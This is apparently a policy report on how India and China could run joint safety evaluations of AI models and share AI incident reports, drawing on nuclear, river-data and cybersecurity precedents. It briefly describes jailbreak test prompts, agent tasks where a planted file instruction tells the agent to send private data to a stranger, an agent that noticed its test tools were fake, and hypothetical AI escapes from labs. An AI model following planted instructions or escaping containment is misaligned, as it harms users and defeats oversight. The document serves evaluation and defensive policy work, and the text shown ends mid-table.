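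Argentina and Brazil settled their dam dispute in 1979, in an agreement with Paraguay. Brazil then quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Afterward, both countries' armed forces worried more about distant powers than about each other. Elected civilians replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983, and Brazil's military rule ended in 1985. But a study from the LSE traces the beginnings of nuclear cooperation to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when both countries were still under military rule, so democracy may not be what made the inspections possible.

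Argentina and Brazil remained suspicious of each other after military rule ended. In October 1985 a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route and flew twice over Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*. A month later Argentina proposed mutual checks, but Brazil agreed only to a working group. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed shafts in the Amazon that the air force had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

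Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, responded by inviting his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to visit Pilcaniyeu. Sarney came in July 1987 and showed Alfonsín a Brazilian enrichment plant the next year. They also turned the working group into a permanent committee that met every 120 days. Opposition parties then won power in both countries and took the project further. In 1990 the new Brazilian president, Fernando Collor, publicly sealed one of the shafts, and he and Argentina's Carlos Menem agreed on a common system for tracking nuclear material.

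The Argentine and Brazilian negotiators had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly, but they realised that if a Brazilian government inspector found uranium missing in Argentina, the two governments would immediately be in open conflict. So they put an agency between the two governments, which one Brazilian safeguards expert compared to putting cotton wool between two crystals.

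Argentina and Brazil share control of ABACC equally. Each appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and six of the twelve officials in its secretariat, and an Argentine and a Brazilian take turns each year as the secretariat's head. The office in Rio de Janeiro also has eleven support staff. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They are specialists from the two countries' nuclear industries who leave their usual jobs for particular missions.

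ABACC's inspectors carried out 112 inspections in 2024, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to check the design of facilities, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They took 1,581 measurements, applied 1,265 seals and used 47 of the agency's own cameras. The inspections took 543 days of inspectors' time, about what two or three full-time employees work in a year. The number of inspections varies little, with 108 in 2023, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), and 119 in 2025, when the agency's website listed 98 inspectors and 75 facilities. ABACC says it completed all its planned inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2026 it was training ten new Argentine inspectors.

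ABACC has succeeded with a small permanent staff. An AI testing office could copy much of its design, including the equal shares, the alternating head and the borrowed specialists. Brazil, which belongs to BRICS, has 35 years of experience with the arrangement and could advise the group.

Cooperation would be harder for India and China than it was for Argentina and Brazil, which had no nuclear weapons and had settled their main territorial quarrel twelve years before they founded ABACC. India and China both have nuclear weapons and still dispute their border. ABACC also has outside support from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the same plants under an agreement with Argentina and Brazil. It took three years to convince the IAEA that ABACC could do the job. No body like the IAEA exists to check what an Indian-Chinese office reported about an AI model.

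### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Uranium is easy to account for because a given quantity can only be in one place. The stock at the start of the year, plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the stock at the end, and if ten kilograms are missing, somebody has to explain where they went. An AI model is a file that can be copied without changing the original, so an inspector who finds it in its proper place can't tell how many copies exist elsewhere. Seals and cameras can guard a computer, but they can't show what data left it before they were installed.

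Chips, like uranium, are expensive physical objects that an inspector can count, which is why many proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on them. But a count of chips shows only how much computing a country could do. It would not reveal that someone had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, because removing them takes little computing.

The ease of copying models also helps in one respect, because it lets rivals check each other's tests. Indian and Chinese engineers can repeat a test of an open-weight model as often as they like without leaving their own countries. By contrast, the Americans had to fly 59 tonnes of equipment to Kazakhstan to measure a single explosion, and nobody could repeat the measurement.

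The lack of a common unit is a more serious problem. The 1974 treaty prohibits any test with "a yield exceeding 150 kilotons", according to the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Americans and Soviets agreed on what a kiloton was, even though they disagreed about how to measure a test's yield. AI has no such unit for danger, and scores vary with the testers' methods. If a Chinese team gets a model to complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks and an Indian team gets it to complete 40%, the Chinese team may simply be better at drawing out what the model can do. The higher score shows that the model can do at least that much under those conditions, and the lower score doesn't rule that out.

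Errors are also harder to cancel out. Van der Vink and Paine explain that combining Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of K, reduces the factor to K^(1/√Z). Three seismic methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 when used together. This works only if the methods go wrong for different reasons. If a developer has trained a model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, India's score and China's score will both be too high, and averaging them won't correct the error.

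India and China could still define a unit for a limited purpose, such as the share of 1,000 agreed requests for help with fraud that a model refuses. They would then have to decide what share is good enough, and they couldn't settle that by science alone. In 1974 the head of the American arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow, and before the Soviets could reply, his secretary of state raised it to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mainly because it interfered little with American weapons. Beijing would have a similar reason to prefer a pass mark that Chinese models already meet.

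## How a joint evaluation of AI models would run

India and China could start by checking whether two teams that test the same model get the same score, and agree on a pass mark later. Even this first step is difficult. A network of AI safety institutes, most of them from governments on friendly terms with each other, has worked on it since November 2024, and its reports describe in detail what goes wrong.

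### The network and its three exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the same ten members after the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul.

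| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Answers to harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Several, unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking tasks |

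The pilot used easy tests because the teams wanted to study the procedure. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American team scored Llama at 96.4% on arithmetic problems, while Singapore's team got 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had used different rules for picking the final answer out of the model's text and had given the model different amounts of room to reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the teams wrote different instructions on purpose. The American team, which spent extra time improving its instructions, got 82.7 out of 100, and the British team got 73.3.

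Singapore led the second exercise, for which the institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

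The third exercise moved on to agents, which are models that can use software tools to take actions such as reading files or sending money. Nine members took part, but not the United States. Some tasks were direct requests to commit fraud. Others were harmless tasks in which a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of about 46% for one of the two models tested and 23% for the other.

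Those low rates reflect more than safety. When tested in English, the agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks, often because they used a tool wrongly or the tool didn't work. Some also noticed that the tools were fake. One agent filled in a false application for an American social security number and then advised using such simulations ethically. We can't easily tell what it would have done with a real form.

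*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise by the network as of November 2026. South Korea and Singapore jointly ran a further test of agents, described in Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The network's main product in 2026 was its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep logs. The network had published three joint exercises in nine months and then none for well over a year. India and China would do well to promise one small test a year and keep to it.

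### Who would test for India and China

India's obvious candidate is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which a central office works through universities, research institutes and companies. Each partner sets up a "cell" to do the technical work the centre assigns. According to IndiaAI's call for partners, open until July 2025, the mandate covers research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems, along with guidelines and training, but doesn't mention testing models with other governments.

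The institute leads eight projects, including work on bias, privacy, watermarks and deepfake detection, according to IBEF, an Indian government-backed trade promotion body. That experience would help with a test on fraud, but testing the most capable models is quite different work. Sources also disagree about how much of an institute India has. Official pages call it established, but the headline of an October 2026 opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), implies that India still lacks one. A week earlier, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate over whether India needs independent testing and binding oversight.

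India probably has enough computing power. When the government announced the institute, it also promised access to more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The largest model the network has named, Llama-3.1 405B, takes up 810 gigabytes (405 billion parameters at two bytes each), so it fits on eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. India is more likely to run short of experienced testers. It could look for them in the working group on safe AI led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. According to IBEF, the group has been planning an "AI Safety Commons" that would offer test sets and tools to developing countries.

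China has no single state institute like Britain's. Several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, mainly to represent the country to foreign institutes. Separate organisations do the testing. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry that has run safety benchmarks on Chinese models. The Shanghai laboratory also has the technical skill, but it builds open-weight models, so India might reasonably object to it as a tester.

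Within BRICS, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main research organisation, has come closest to asking for a joint evaluation. At an online meeting of science academies in June 2026, it called for "collaborative" benchmarks of AI readiness and for "responsible AI evaluation mechanisms" that deal with bias, reliability and local context, according to New Kerala's *BRICS Science Academies Forge AI Declaration for Global South Cooperation* (2026). Little of this remained in the final statement, which the Chinese and Indian academies both endorsed. The Indian National Science Academy's text lists "benchmarking of AI tools" among the tasks of a BRICS research network, which it describes as "one possible mechanism". Academies can't commit their governments, but American and Soviet scientists didn't wait for their governments before starting the work that put seismic stations around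 a nuclear test site in 1986.

*Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026) recommends a more ambitious step, BRICS guidelines on AI security that would cover certification as well as assessment. Certification seems the wrong place to start. If a certificate decides whether a company can sell its model in eleven countries, each government has a strong reason to skew the results. Governments have much less reason to do so in a joint measurement with no commercial consequence. Common guidelines would be easier to write after the two sides had run a few tests and seen where they disagreed.

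### Choosing the model and the risk

Suppose India and China agree to test whether a popular Chinese open-weight model refuses to help with bank fraud.

An outsider can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers. The developer sees every prompt, can suspend the tester's account and can change the model between India's run and China's. A government that wants early or special access has to ask for it. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, said that India was in talks with the United States about access to Project Glasswing. Through this project, the American company Anthropic lets selected organisations use an advanced model to find security flaws. India had meanwhile begun testing its systems with the models it already had, which Krishnan thought could do 60–70% of the work, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's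 AI model* (2026).

The teams do not need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer has published the file under a licence that lets others run it. The developer cannot change the model between the two runs, and the teams can compare hashes to make sure they have the same file.

Either side could still manipulate the choice of model. Chinese officials could steer the programme towards a model whose developer has worked hard on refusals. Indian officials could pick one with a poor reputation and then use the score as an argument for keeping Chinese software out. Agreeing on a rule beforehand would prevent most of this. For example, they could always test the Chinese model with the most downloads in the previous quarter. They could also add a model from a third country, which would let them name both models without disclosing which score belonged to which,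 as Vij and colleagues did for the two models in the network's second exercise.

The downloaded file could also score worse than the company's own chatbot, which may have extra filters. And since anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, the refusal rate applies only to unaltered copies.

The joint evaluation could cover only released models, because developers decide who sees unreleased ones and neither government would let its rival examine a leading company's next product. The results would therefore always arrive after a model was public, in time to warn banks but too late to delay the release.

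A joint evaluation would also have to exclude tests that draw on military or biological secrets. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute has argued that even within the network, evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold test sets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with what they learn about jailbreaks. If close allies withhold this material from each other, India and China certainly will. Each could run such tests alone and share only the result, but the other couldn't check it.

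### Agreeing on prompts, languages and settings

The two sides need to agree on what counts as harm before anyone writes a prompt. Graders in the third exercise couldn't always agree. They asked whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The first question would be political for India and China, since Beijing blocks many foreign sites. Laws also differ. One prompt in the second exercise tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Bank fraud is a good subject partly because it is a crime in both countries and neither government defends it.

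Suppose the teams settle on 500 prompts, half in Hindi and half in Mandarin. If one team wrote all of them, it could make them so obviously criminal that any model would refuse, or so vague that a model would have no good reason to refuse. Each team could therefore write half of the prompts in each language, and the other could check them. Vij and colleagues advise against literal translation, because names, places and customs need to suit the language. A Hindi prompt about a payment app that nobody in India uses would be a poor test. Translating tests for agents is much harder. For the third exercise the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and some tools failed because a name had changed in the task but not in the code. Plain questions and answers are enough for a first round.

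An Indian official might also worry that the Chinese team would pass the prompts to the developer, which could then train the model to refuse exactly those. If the model's weights are open, the teams can prevent this by testing a version released before they wrote the prompts, since the developer can't have trained it on them. The teams would need new prompts for the next round.

The teams should add some harmless requests too, such as a customer asking how to report a stolen card. Otherwise a model that refused everything would score 100%.

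Then come the settings:

- the exact file, and whether the team has compressed it to save memory
- the standing instructions the model sees before each prompt
- the temperature, which controls how random its answers are
- the maximum length of an answer
- the number of attempts at each prompt
- the rule for scoring an answer

A team that wanted a flattering score could give the model a standing instruction to be cautious, or set the maximum answer length so low that answers stopped before the harmful part. Requiring both teams to use one shared file for all the settings would make either trick visible.

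The choice of tasks affected the results most, so negotiators needn't argue equally hard over every item. In the hacking part of the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions or removing a single tool. A higher temperature worsened one model's performance but didn't affect the other's. In South Korea's separate tests of fraud and data leaks, temperature had no significant effect.

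Repeated attempts are worth the trouble. On one set of 79 hacking tasks, the two models had mixed results on 49% and 57% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, so the results of a single run would have been fairly random. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Repetition also matches how criminals behave, because a fraudster who is refused can ask again. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, five attempts have a 41% chance of getting at least one answer.

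The teams should also write down in advance which comparisons they will make. The pilot's teams discussed this as a remedy for their own disagreements. Five kinds of fraud and two languages give ten comparisons. If these are independent and tested at the usual 95% standard, there is about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap between the two teams even when there is no real difference. Either government could then publicise whichever gap suited it.

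### Running the test and explaining a six-point gap

In the network, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Adan and colleagues coded what every member did and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but others ran and scored them, using a method designed elsewhere. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. The test languages included Hindi and Telugu, although no Indian institute took part. Automatic scoring was least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili.

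Friendly states can accept a division of labour in which one side runs the test and the other only translates. India and China would each have to run the whole test, because a side that only translated would have no reason to believe the result.

Suppose each team tests the model on the same 500 prompts and, for simplicity, counts one answer per prompt. The Chinese team reports that the model refused 450 requests, or 90%, and the Indian team reports 420, or 84%.

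The teams should first ask whether chance could explain the six-point gap. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500), or about 2.1 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, would run from about 1.8 to 10.2 points, which excludes zero. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 times. With 156 prompts, the number of tasks per language in the third exercise, the interval would run from about −1.4 to 13.4 points, and the teams couldn't rule out chance.

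Because both teams used the same prompts, they can also compare the results one by one. Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | Indian run: refused | Indian run: helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese run: refused | 410 | 40 |
| Chinese run: helped | 10 | 40 |

The interval for the gap narrows to about 3.3 to 8.7 points because the teams no longer have to allow for the chance that one of them drew harder prompts. They also have only 50 prompts to read, the ones on which the runs disagree.

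The most likely cause is the scoring rule. Both teams would probably use another AI model as a judge, since grading thousands of answers by hand is slow. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human graders on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help. If the two teams used different judges, an error rate like that could by itself produce a six-point gap.

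Suppose that 18 of the 40 answers that only the Chinese team counted as refusals are of this kind. Under the stricter rule, the Chinese team's count of refusals falls to 432, or 86.4%. In nine more cases, the Chinese run cut the answer off early, and with a longer limit the model goes on to explain the fraud. That lowers the count to 423, or 84.6%, and the remaining gap of 0.6 points is well within what chance could produce. These numbers are invented, but the pilot's gap of 6.5 points between Singapore and the United States closed in much the same way.

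It closed because the teams showed each other their code and logs, which a distrustful partner could refuse to do. Chinese officials might cite state secrets, or Indian officials might suspect that the request was a way to study their computers. The agreement should therefore require each team to hand over its settings file and every prompt and answer along with its score. These can be plain text files with invented customer names, which reveal little about either side's computers and contain no citizen's personal data. Graders from both countries could then mark the disputed answers without knowing which team's run produced them.

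A team could still invent its answers or run the test ten times and submit the best result. But the other team has the same model and settings, so it can repeat a sample of the run. Small differences would be normal, especially if the Chinese team used Huawei chips and the Indian team used Nvidia ones, because tiny rounding differences can change a word and then the rest of the answer. Australia and Japan reran parts of the second exercise partly to check for such effects. Dozens of answers that the other team couldn't reproduce would be hard to explain by rounding.

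If the gap remained after all this, the teams could ask testers in Brazil to run the same files, or report both scores and say that they couldn't explain the difference. Openly reporting a six-point disagreement would be an acceptable result for a first year.

### Deciding what to publish

The prompts that got the model to help with fraud should go first to the developer and the two governments, because publishing them immediately would give criminals working instructions. The method, overall scores and harmless examples can be public.

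China would have the most reason to object, since the model is Chinese and 84% means that about one fraudulent request in six succeeded. Beijing could block publication if its consent were required, and might agree to test only models it expected to do well if publication were automatic. The network has largely avoided this problem by stressing methods over results and, since the pilot, leaving model names off the scores. National interests still matter there, though. In a statement about the network's discussions, the American standards agency NIST (2026) promised that its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests".

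A fair compromise would be to let each government attach its own comment and to publish both scores after 90 days, which would give the developer time to release a safer version. China would lose little by accepting this, because the model's weights are public. An Indian team that had learned the method could write new prompts, test the model again and publish the score without asking anyone.

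## How incident reports would pass between rivals

Both governments agree on the timetable for a joint evaluation, but an incident can happen at any time, and whoever notices it first has to decide quickly how much to tell a rival. The sender is often most reluctant to share the details that would help the rival most, because the rival could use a precise description of a fault to exploit it, and may also learn from it that the sender's own bank or laboratory was careless.

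Rivals have for decades warned each other about hazards heading the recipient's way, such as a flood coming downriver, where the sender may have done nothing wrong. They are much less willing to admit their own failures, such as a test from which an AI agent escaped.

### One report, from detection to repair

Suppose an Indian bank uses a Chinese open-weight model to answer its customers, and an engineer notices that certain messages make the model reveal other people's balances. The bank must report the problem within six hours to CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, under directions the team issued in 2022.

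Officials then have to classify the fault. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. If the engineer found the fault before any balance leaked, it is a hazard, which is easier to report to a rival because nobody has been hurt yet.

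CERT-In must also decide whether the incident concerns China at all. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling, and proposes a common framework that would still let each government choose its own response. India and China could begin with a simpler test, which is whether the recipient could use the report. China could in this case, because its own banks may run the same model. If the fault were instead in the Indian bank's database, the report would be of no use to China.

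The hardest decision is what to disclose. CERT-In could name the model and advise banks to cut off its access to account data. It could also describe the type of message that causes the leak. Or it could send the exact messages. The developer could then reproduce the fault in minutes, but a thief who obtained the messages could use them on any Indian bank that hadn't yet fixed it.

Security researchers usually give the full details of a weakness to the product's maker first and publish them after the repair. Chinese law complicates this because rules from 2021 require a company that learns of a weakness in its software product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council that these reports reach organisations linked to China's civilian intelligence service. If the rules cover AI models, anything India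 tells a Chinese developer in confidence may soon reach Chinese spies. The rules also forbid people in China from sending details of unpublished weaknesses abroad, except to the product's maker, so a Chinese engineer who found the fault first might break the law by warning CERT-In.

India could protect itself by reporting in two stages. CERT-In could send the protective advice on the first day and the exact messages a month later. If 100 Indian companies run the model, and half of those still exposed fix the fault each week, only about six would remain exposed after four weeks. However, the developer would have to wait a month for the details it needs, and criminals might find the fault themselves in the meantime.

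The report then has to reach someone who can act on it, so each side needs an encrypted channel and an official on duty at night. Emergency teams already label messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The recipient should confirm that the report arrived, try to reproduce the fault and tell the sender later what it did in response. Without that last step, the sender can't tell whether its warning was useful or the recipient just filed it.

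### China's river data

The closest precedent between India and China is the flood-season data that China sends India. The Brahmaputra rises in Tibet, where it is called the Yarlung Tsangpo, and often floods the north-eastern Indian state of Assam. Under a 2002 agreement, China provides data twice a day in the flood season, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. The readings cover water level, flow and rainfall at three stations in Tibet. The season originally ran from 1 June to 15 October, and a 2013 revision moved the start to 15 May. India pays 850,000 yuan (about $120,000) a year for hydrological data. A similar agreement from 2005 covers the Sutlej, which also rises in Tibet.

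Sharing these readings is about as easy as sharing between rivals gets. Nobody is to blame for rain, the readings reveal few secrets, and India notices within hours if one is missing. An AI incident channel would lack that last advantage, because incidents don't follow a schedule. The two sides could partly restore it by exchanging a message every month, even when there is nothing to report, so that a missing message would be a visible breach.

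Even so, India stopped receiving China's river data in 2017. On 18 August, India's foreign ministry announced that none of the season's data had come. Indian and Chinese troops were then in a stand-off at Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim. The ministry's spokesman did not link the missing data to the stand-off and mentioned "technical issues", according to Business Standard's *China didn't share hydrological data on Brahmaputra*. China later said it was renovating its stations after flood damage. But the BBC reported that September that China was still sending data to Bangladesh, further down the same river, which makes the technical explanation hard to believe.

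Doklam can't be the whole explanation either. The data should have started arriving on 15 May, about a month before the stand-off began. India had just refused to attend China's first big Belt and Road summit, which opened on 14 May, so Beijing may already have been annoyed. The evidence suggests that the decision was political, but doesn't clearly tie it to Doklam.

The stand-off ended in late August. The following March, China agreed to continue the cooperation, citing "humanitarian principles" and the state of bilateral relations, according to Firstpost. The Quint reports that data sharing resumed in 2018. That June, officials signed a new five-year agreement on the sidelines of the SCO summit in Qingdao.

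What happened after the deadly clash of 2020 is more surprising. The Indian government's reply to parliament, as summarised in Particle.news' *India Raises China's Brahmaputra Dam in Parliament*, gives these dates:

| River | Agreement expired | Data stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmaputra | 5 June 2023 | June 2023 |
| Sutlej | 5 November 2020 | 2022 |

Open Magazine's *A Frank India-China Talk in an Off-track Meeting in Beijing* reports that China withheld the Brahmaputra data from 2022 and that the agreement lapsed in June 2025. The June 2023 date in the reply to parliament is probably the right one, because a five-year agreement starting in June 2018 would have ended then.

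If so, China went on sending Brahmaputra data for about three years after soldiers killed one another, and stopped when the agreement expired. It sent Sutlej data for over a year without an agreement in force. An expiry date lets a government end cooperation without breaking a promise or even announcing a decision. An AI reporting agreement would be more durable if it stayed in force until one side gave, say, six months' notice.

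River data sharing has been slow to resume, even as relations have improved. In January 2025 the two governments agreed to hold an early meeting of their river experts to discuss resuming it, according to Saxena and Mehra. That August, China promised to share river information in emergencies on humanitarian grounds. The Week's *Amid warming ties, India pushes China for transborder rivers, hydro projects meet* (2026) reports that India was still pressing for the experts to meet a year later, during severe floods in Assam. At boundary talks on 25 August 2026, the two governments agreed to hold the meeting in September and to "maintain communication" about data and the lapsed agreements, according to Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the experts had met or that regular data sharing had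 resumed.

China can share information much faster when it wants to. On 26 August 2026 a glacier collapse in Nepal sent a mudslide into a Chinese border port. By 2 September Chinese authorities had confirmed 21 deaths and were still looking for 541 people. Xinhua's *China to continue hydrological information sharing with Nepal to support disaster response* (2026) reports that China was already sending Nepal daily updates on lakes that might burst, although the slide had destroyed monitoring stations. The two countries had not yet signed a regular agreement on river data. A Nepali official quoted in Peoples' Review's *Nepal-China disaster information exchange intensifies after flood* (2026) confirmed that the exchange had become more active. But Nepal is not a rival of China's, and the updates followed a disaster that had killed people on the Chinese side.

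The data India wants is also becoming more sensitive. China is building a huge hydropower project on the Yarlung Tsangpo, close to the Indian border. Once it operates, a sudden rise in the river might be caused by a dam operator instead of rain, and the reading used to warn Assam would also show who had caused the flood. AI reports often reveal fault in the same way. A warning that a Chinese model leaks bank data helps Indian banks protect themselves, but it also exposes a Chinese company's mistake.

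### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

One treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, obliges governments to report their own accidents to rivals. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and India and China both joined within two years.

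The convention applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, the nuclear agency that also inspects plants in Argentina and Brazil. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident. As information becomes available, it must add:

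- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident may develop
- the amount and composition of the release
- the weather and the results of monitoring
- what it is doing to protect people nearby

The information reported is mainly what a neighbour needs to protect its own people. A state can supply some information in confidence, and recipients may use the rest freely. An AI agreement could likewise call for whatever the recipient needs to protect itself and leave the question of blame for later.

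The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has large gaps. The state that had the accident judges whether the radioactive release could matter to another state, and so whether it has to report. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The treaty gives nobody the power to inspect and sets no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government admitted to an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had most probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denies. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source.

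A government could stay silent about an AI failure even more safely than about a reactor accident. Fallout from a sizeable reactor accident drifts over other countries' monitors, so a government that hides one gains a few days at most. A model that nearly escapes from a laboratory leaves no trace abroad, so the convention is a poor guide for near misses like that.

The power companies did more about near misses than the governments did. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members include Indian and Chinese operators. They send WANO reports on faults and close calls, which it circulates to other operators. Experts from one plant also visit and criticise another. WANO keeps both the reports and the criticism confidential, because companies would report fewer mistakes if they expected them to become public.

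A near miss at one plant matters to others because many plants share a design. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant, in Soviet Lithuania, found that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power of a Chernobyl-type reactor. The designers knew about the flaw but didn't correct it, and three years later it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. Copies of an open-weight model are even more alike than reactors of one design, so a near miss at one company is a warning to every other user. But as the Ignalina case shows, a report doesn't help if the designer ignores it.

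Because of WANO's secrecy, outsiders can't tell how much members leave out. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a member, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years. Until the disaster at TEPCO's Fukushima plant in 2011, WANO also used its visits mainly to examine how staff ran a plant, and paid little attention to the plant's design or to preparations for a severe accident.

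Power companies have a better reason to be open with each other than AI developers do. An Indian reactor operator doesn't compete with a Chinese one for customers, and an accident at either can turn the public against both. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 because of an accident in Ukraine. If a Chinese model fails badly, its users may just switch to an American one, so a rival developer could gain from the failure. Companies that use models, such as banks and hospitals, are in a position more like that of power companies, so they would probably make better founding members of an AI version of WANO.

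### The computer emergency teams

India and China already belong to the Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT), a network for handling computer incidents. It began in 2003 with 15 teams from 12 economies and had 33 operational members from 24 economies by the end of 2023 (APCERT, 2024). It counts economies rather than countries because its members include teams from Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Pakistan's national team joined in February 2026, according to ProPakistani's *Pakistan Joins Asia Pacific Cyber Response Network* (2026).

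The network holds a drill every year in which the teams investigate an invented attack and test their procedures against it. The theme in July 2025 was ransomware and generative AI, and the scenarios included harmful code that an AI system had produced unintentionally, according to TWCERT/CC (2025), one of the Taiwanese teams. In the August 2026 scenario, intruders had taken over software that companies use to manage computers remotely. The teams had to work out how the intruders got in and which systems they had reached, and TWCERT/CC also practised giving technical help to the victims. TWCERT/CC (2026) lists 23 participating teams from 18 economies, including India, China, Pakistan and Taiwan.

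India and China also took part in the 2023 drill, when their river agreement had just lapsed and the standoff in Ladakh was still going on. So technical teams can keep meeting when their governments are barely cooperating. One reason is surely that a drill is easy to join, since the attack is fictional, nobody has to admit a fault, and each team works on its own computers.

It is harder to know what the teams tell each other about real attacks. China's national team led APCERT's working group on information sharing in 2023, and CERT-In was a member. CERT-In also joined a smaller group, formed that year, that dealt with unpublished software weaknesses, but the Chinese team did not. China's rule against sending details of such weaknesses abroad may be the reason.

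APCERT would still be a sensible place to start. Its teams have each other's contact details, know the labels for confidential messages and have already practised with an AI scenario. At its November 2025 conference, an engineer from the Chinese team spoke about using language models to secure software, directly after a speaker from Taiwan, according to the programme (APCERT, 2025). A working group on AI incidents would need no new treaty. It would probably do well with attacks on AI systems and with models that leak data. It would be less suited to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because these teams were not trained for that kind of problem.

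### What India, China and the OECD would put in a report

The most developed common form is the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria. OECD staff began with 88, drawn from sources that included an AI incident database and a product recall portal, and shortened the list based on relevance, frequency and expert comments. Countries can adapt the form to their own laws.

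Neither India nor China has a general requirement to report AI incidents as such. Both rely mainly on computer security rules. China's current reporting measures took effect in November 2025.

| Field | OECD framework | India's CERT-In directions | China's 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm linked to an AI system | Computer security incidents, including attacks on AI systems | Computer security incidents above a set severity |
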